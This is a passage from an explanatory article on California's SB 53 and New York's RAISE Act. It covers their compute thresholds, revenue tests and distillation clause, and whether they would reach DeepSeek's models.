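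A year later he signed SB 53, which still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in Europe. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test spares smaller companies this last requirement, but it doesn't extend the law to a model that DeepSeek trains with a tenth of the threshold compute. But the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

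New York's RAISE Act came closer to dealing with DeepSeek's methods. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of those, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using distillation that January, though lawmakers may not have written the clause in response. V3's reported cost of $5.576 million would have been just above the limit, but the clause would have applied only if DeepSeek had distilled V3 from a model that met the first test. Regulators would have had to prove both the distillation and the teacher model's training compute, which American developers usually keep secret.

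Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
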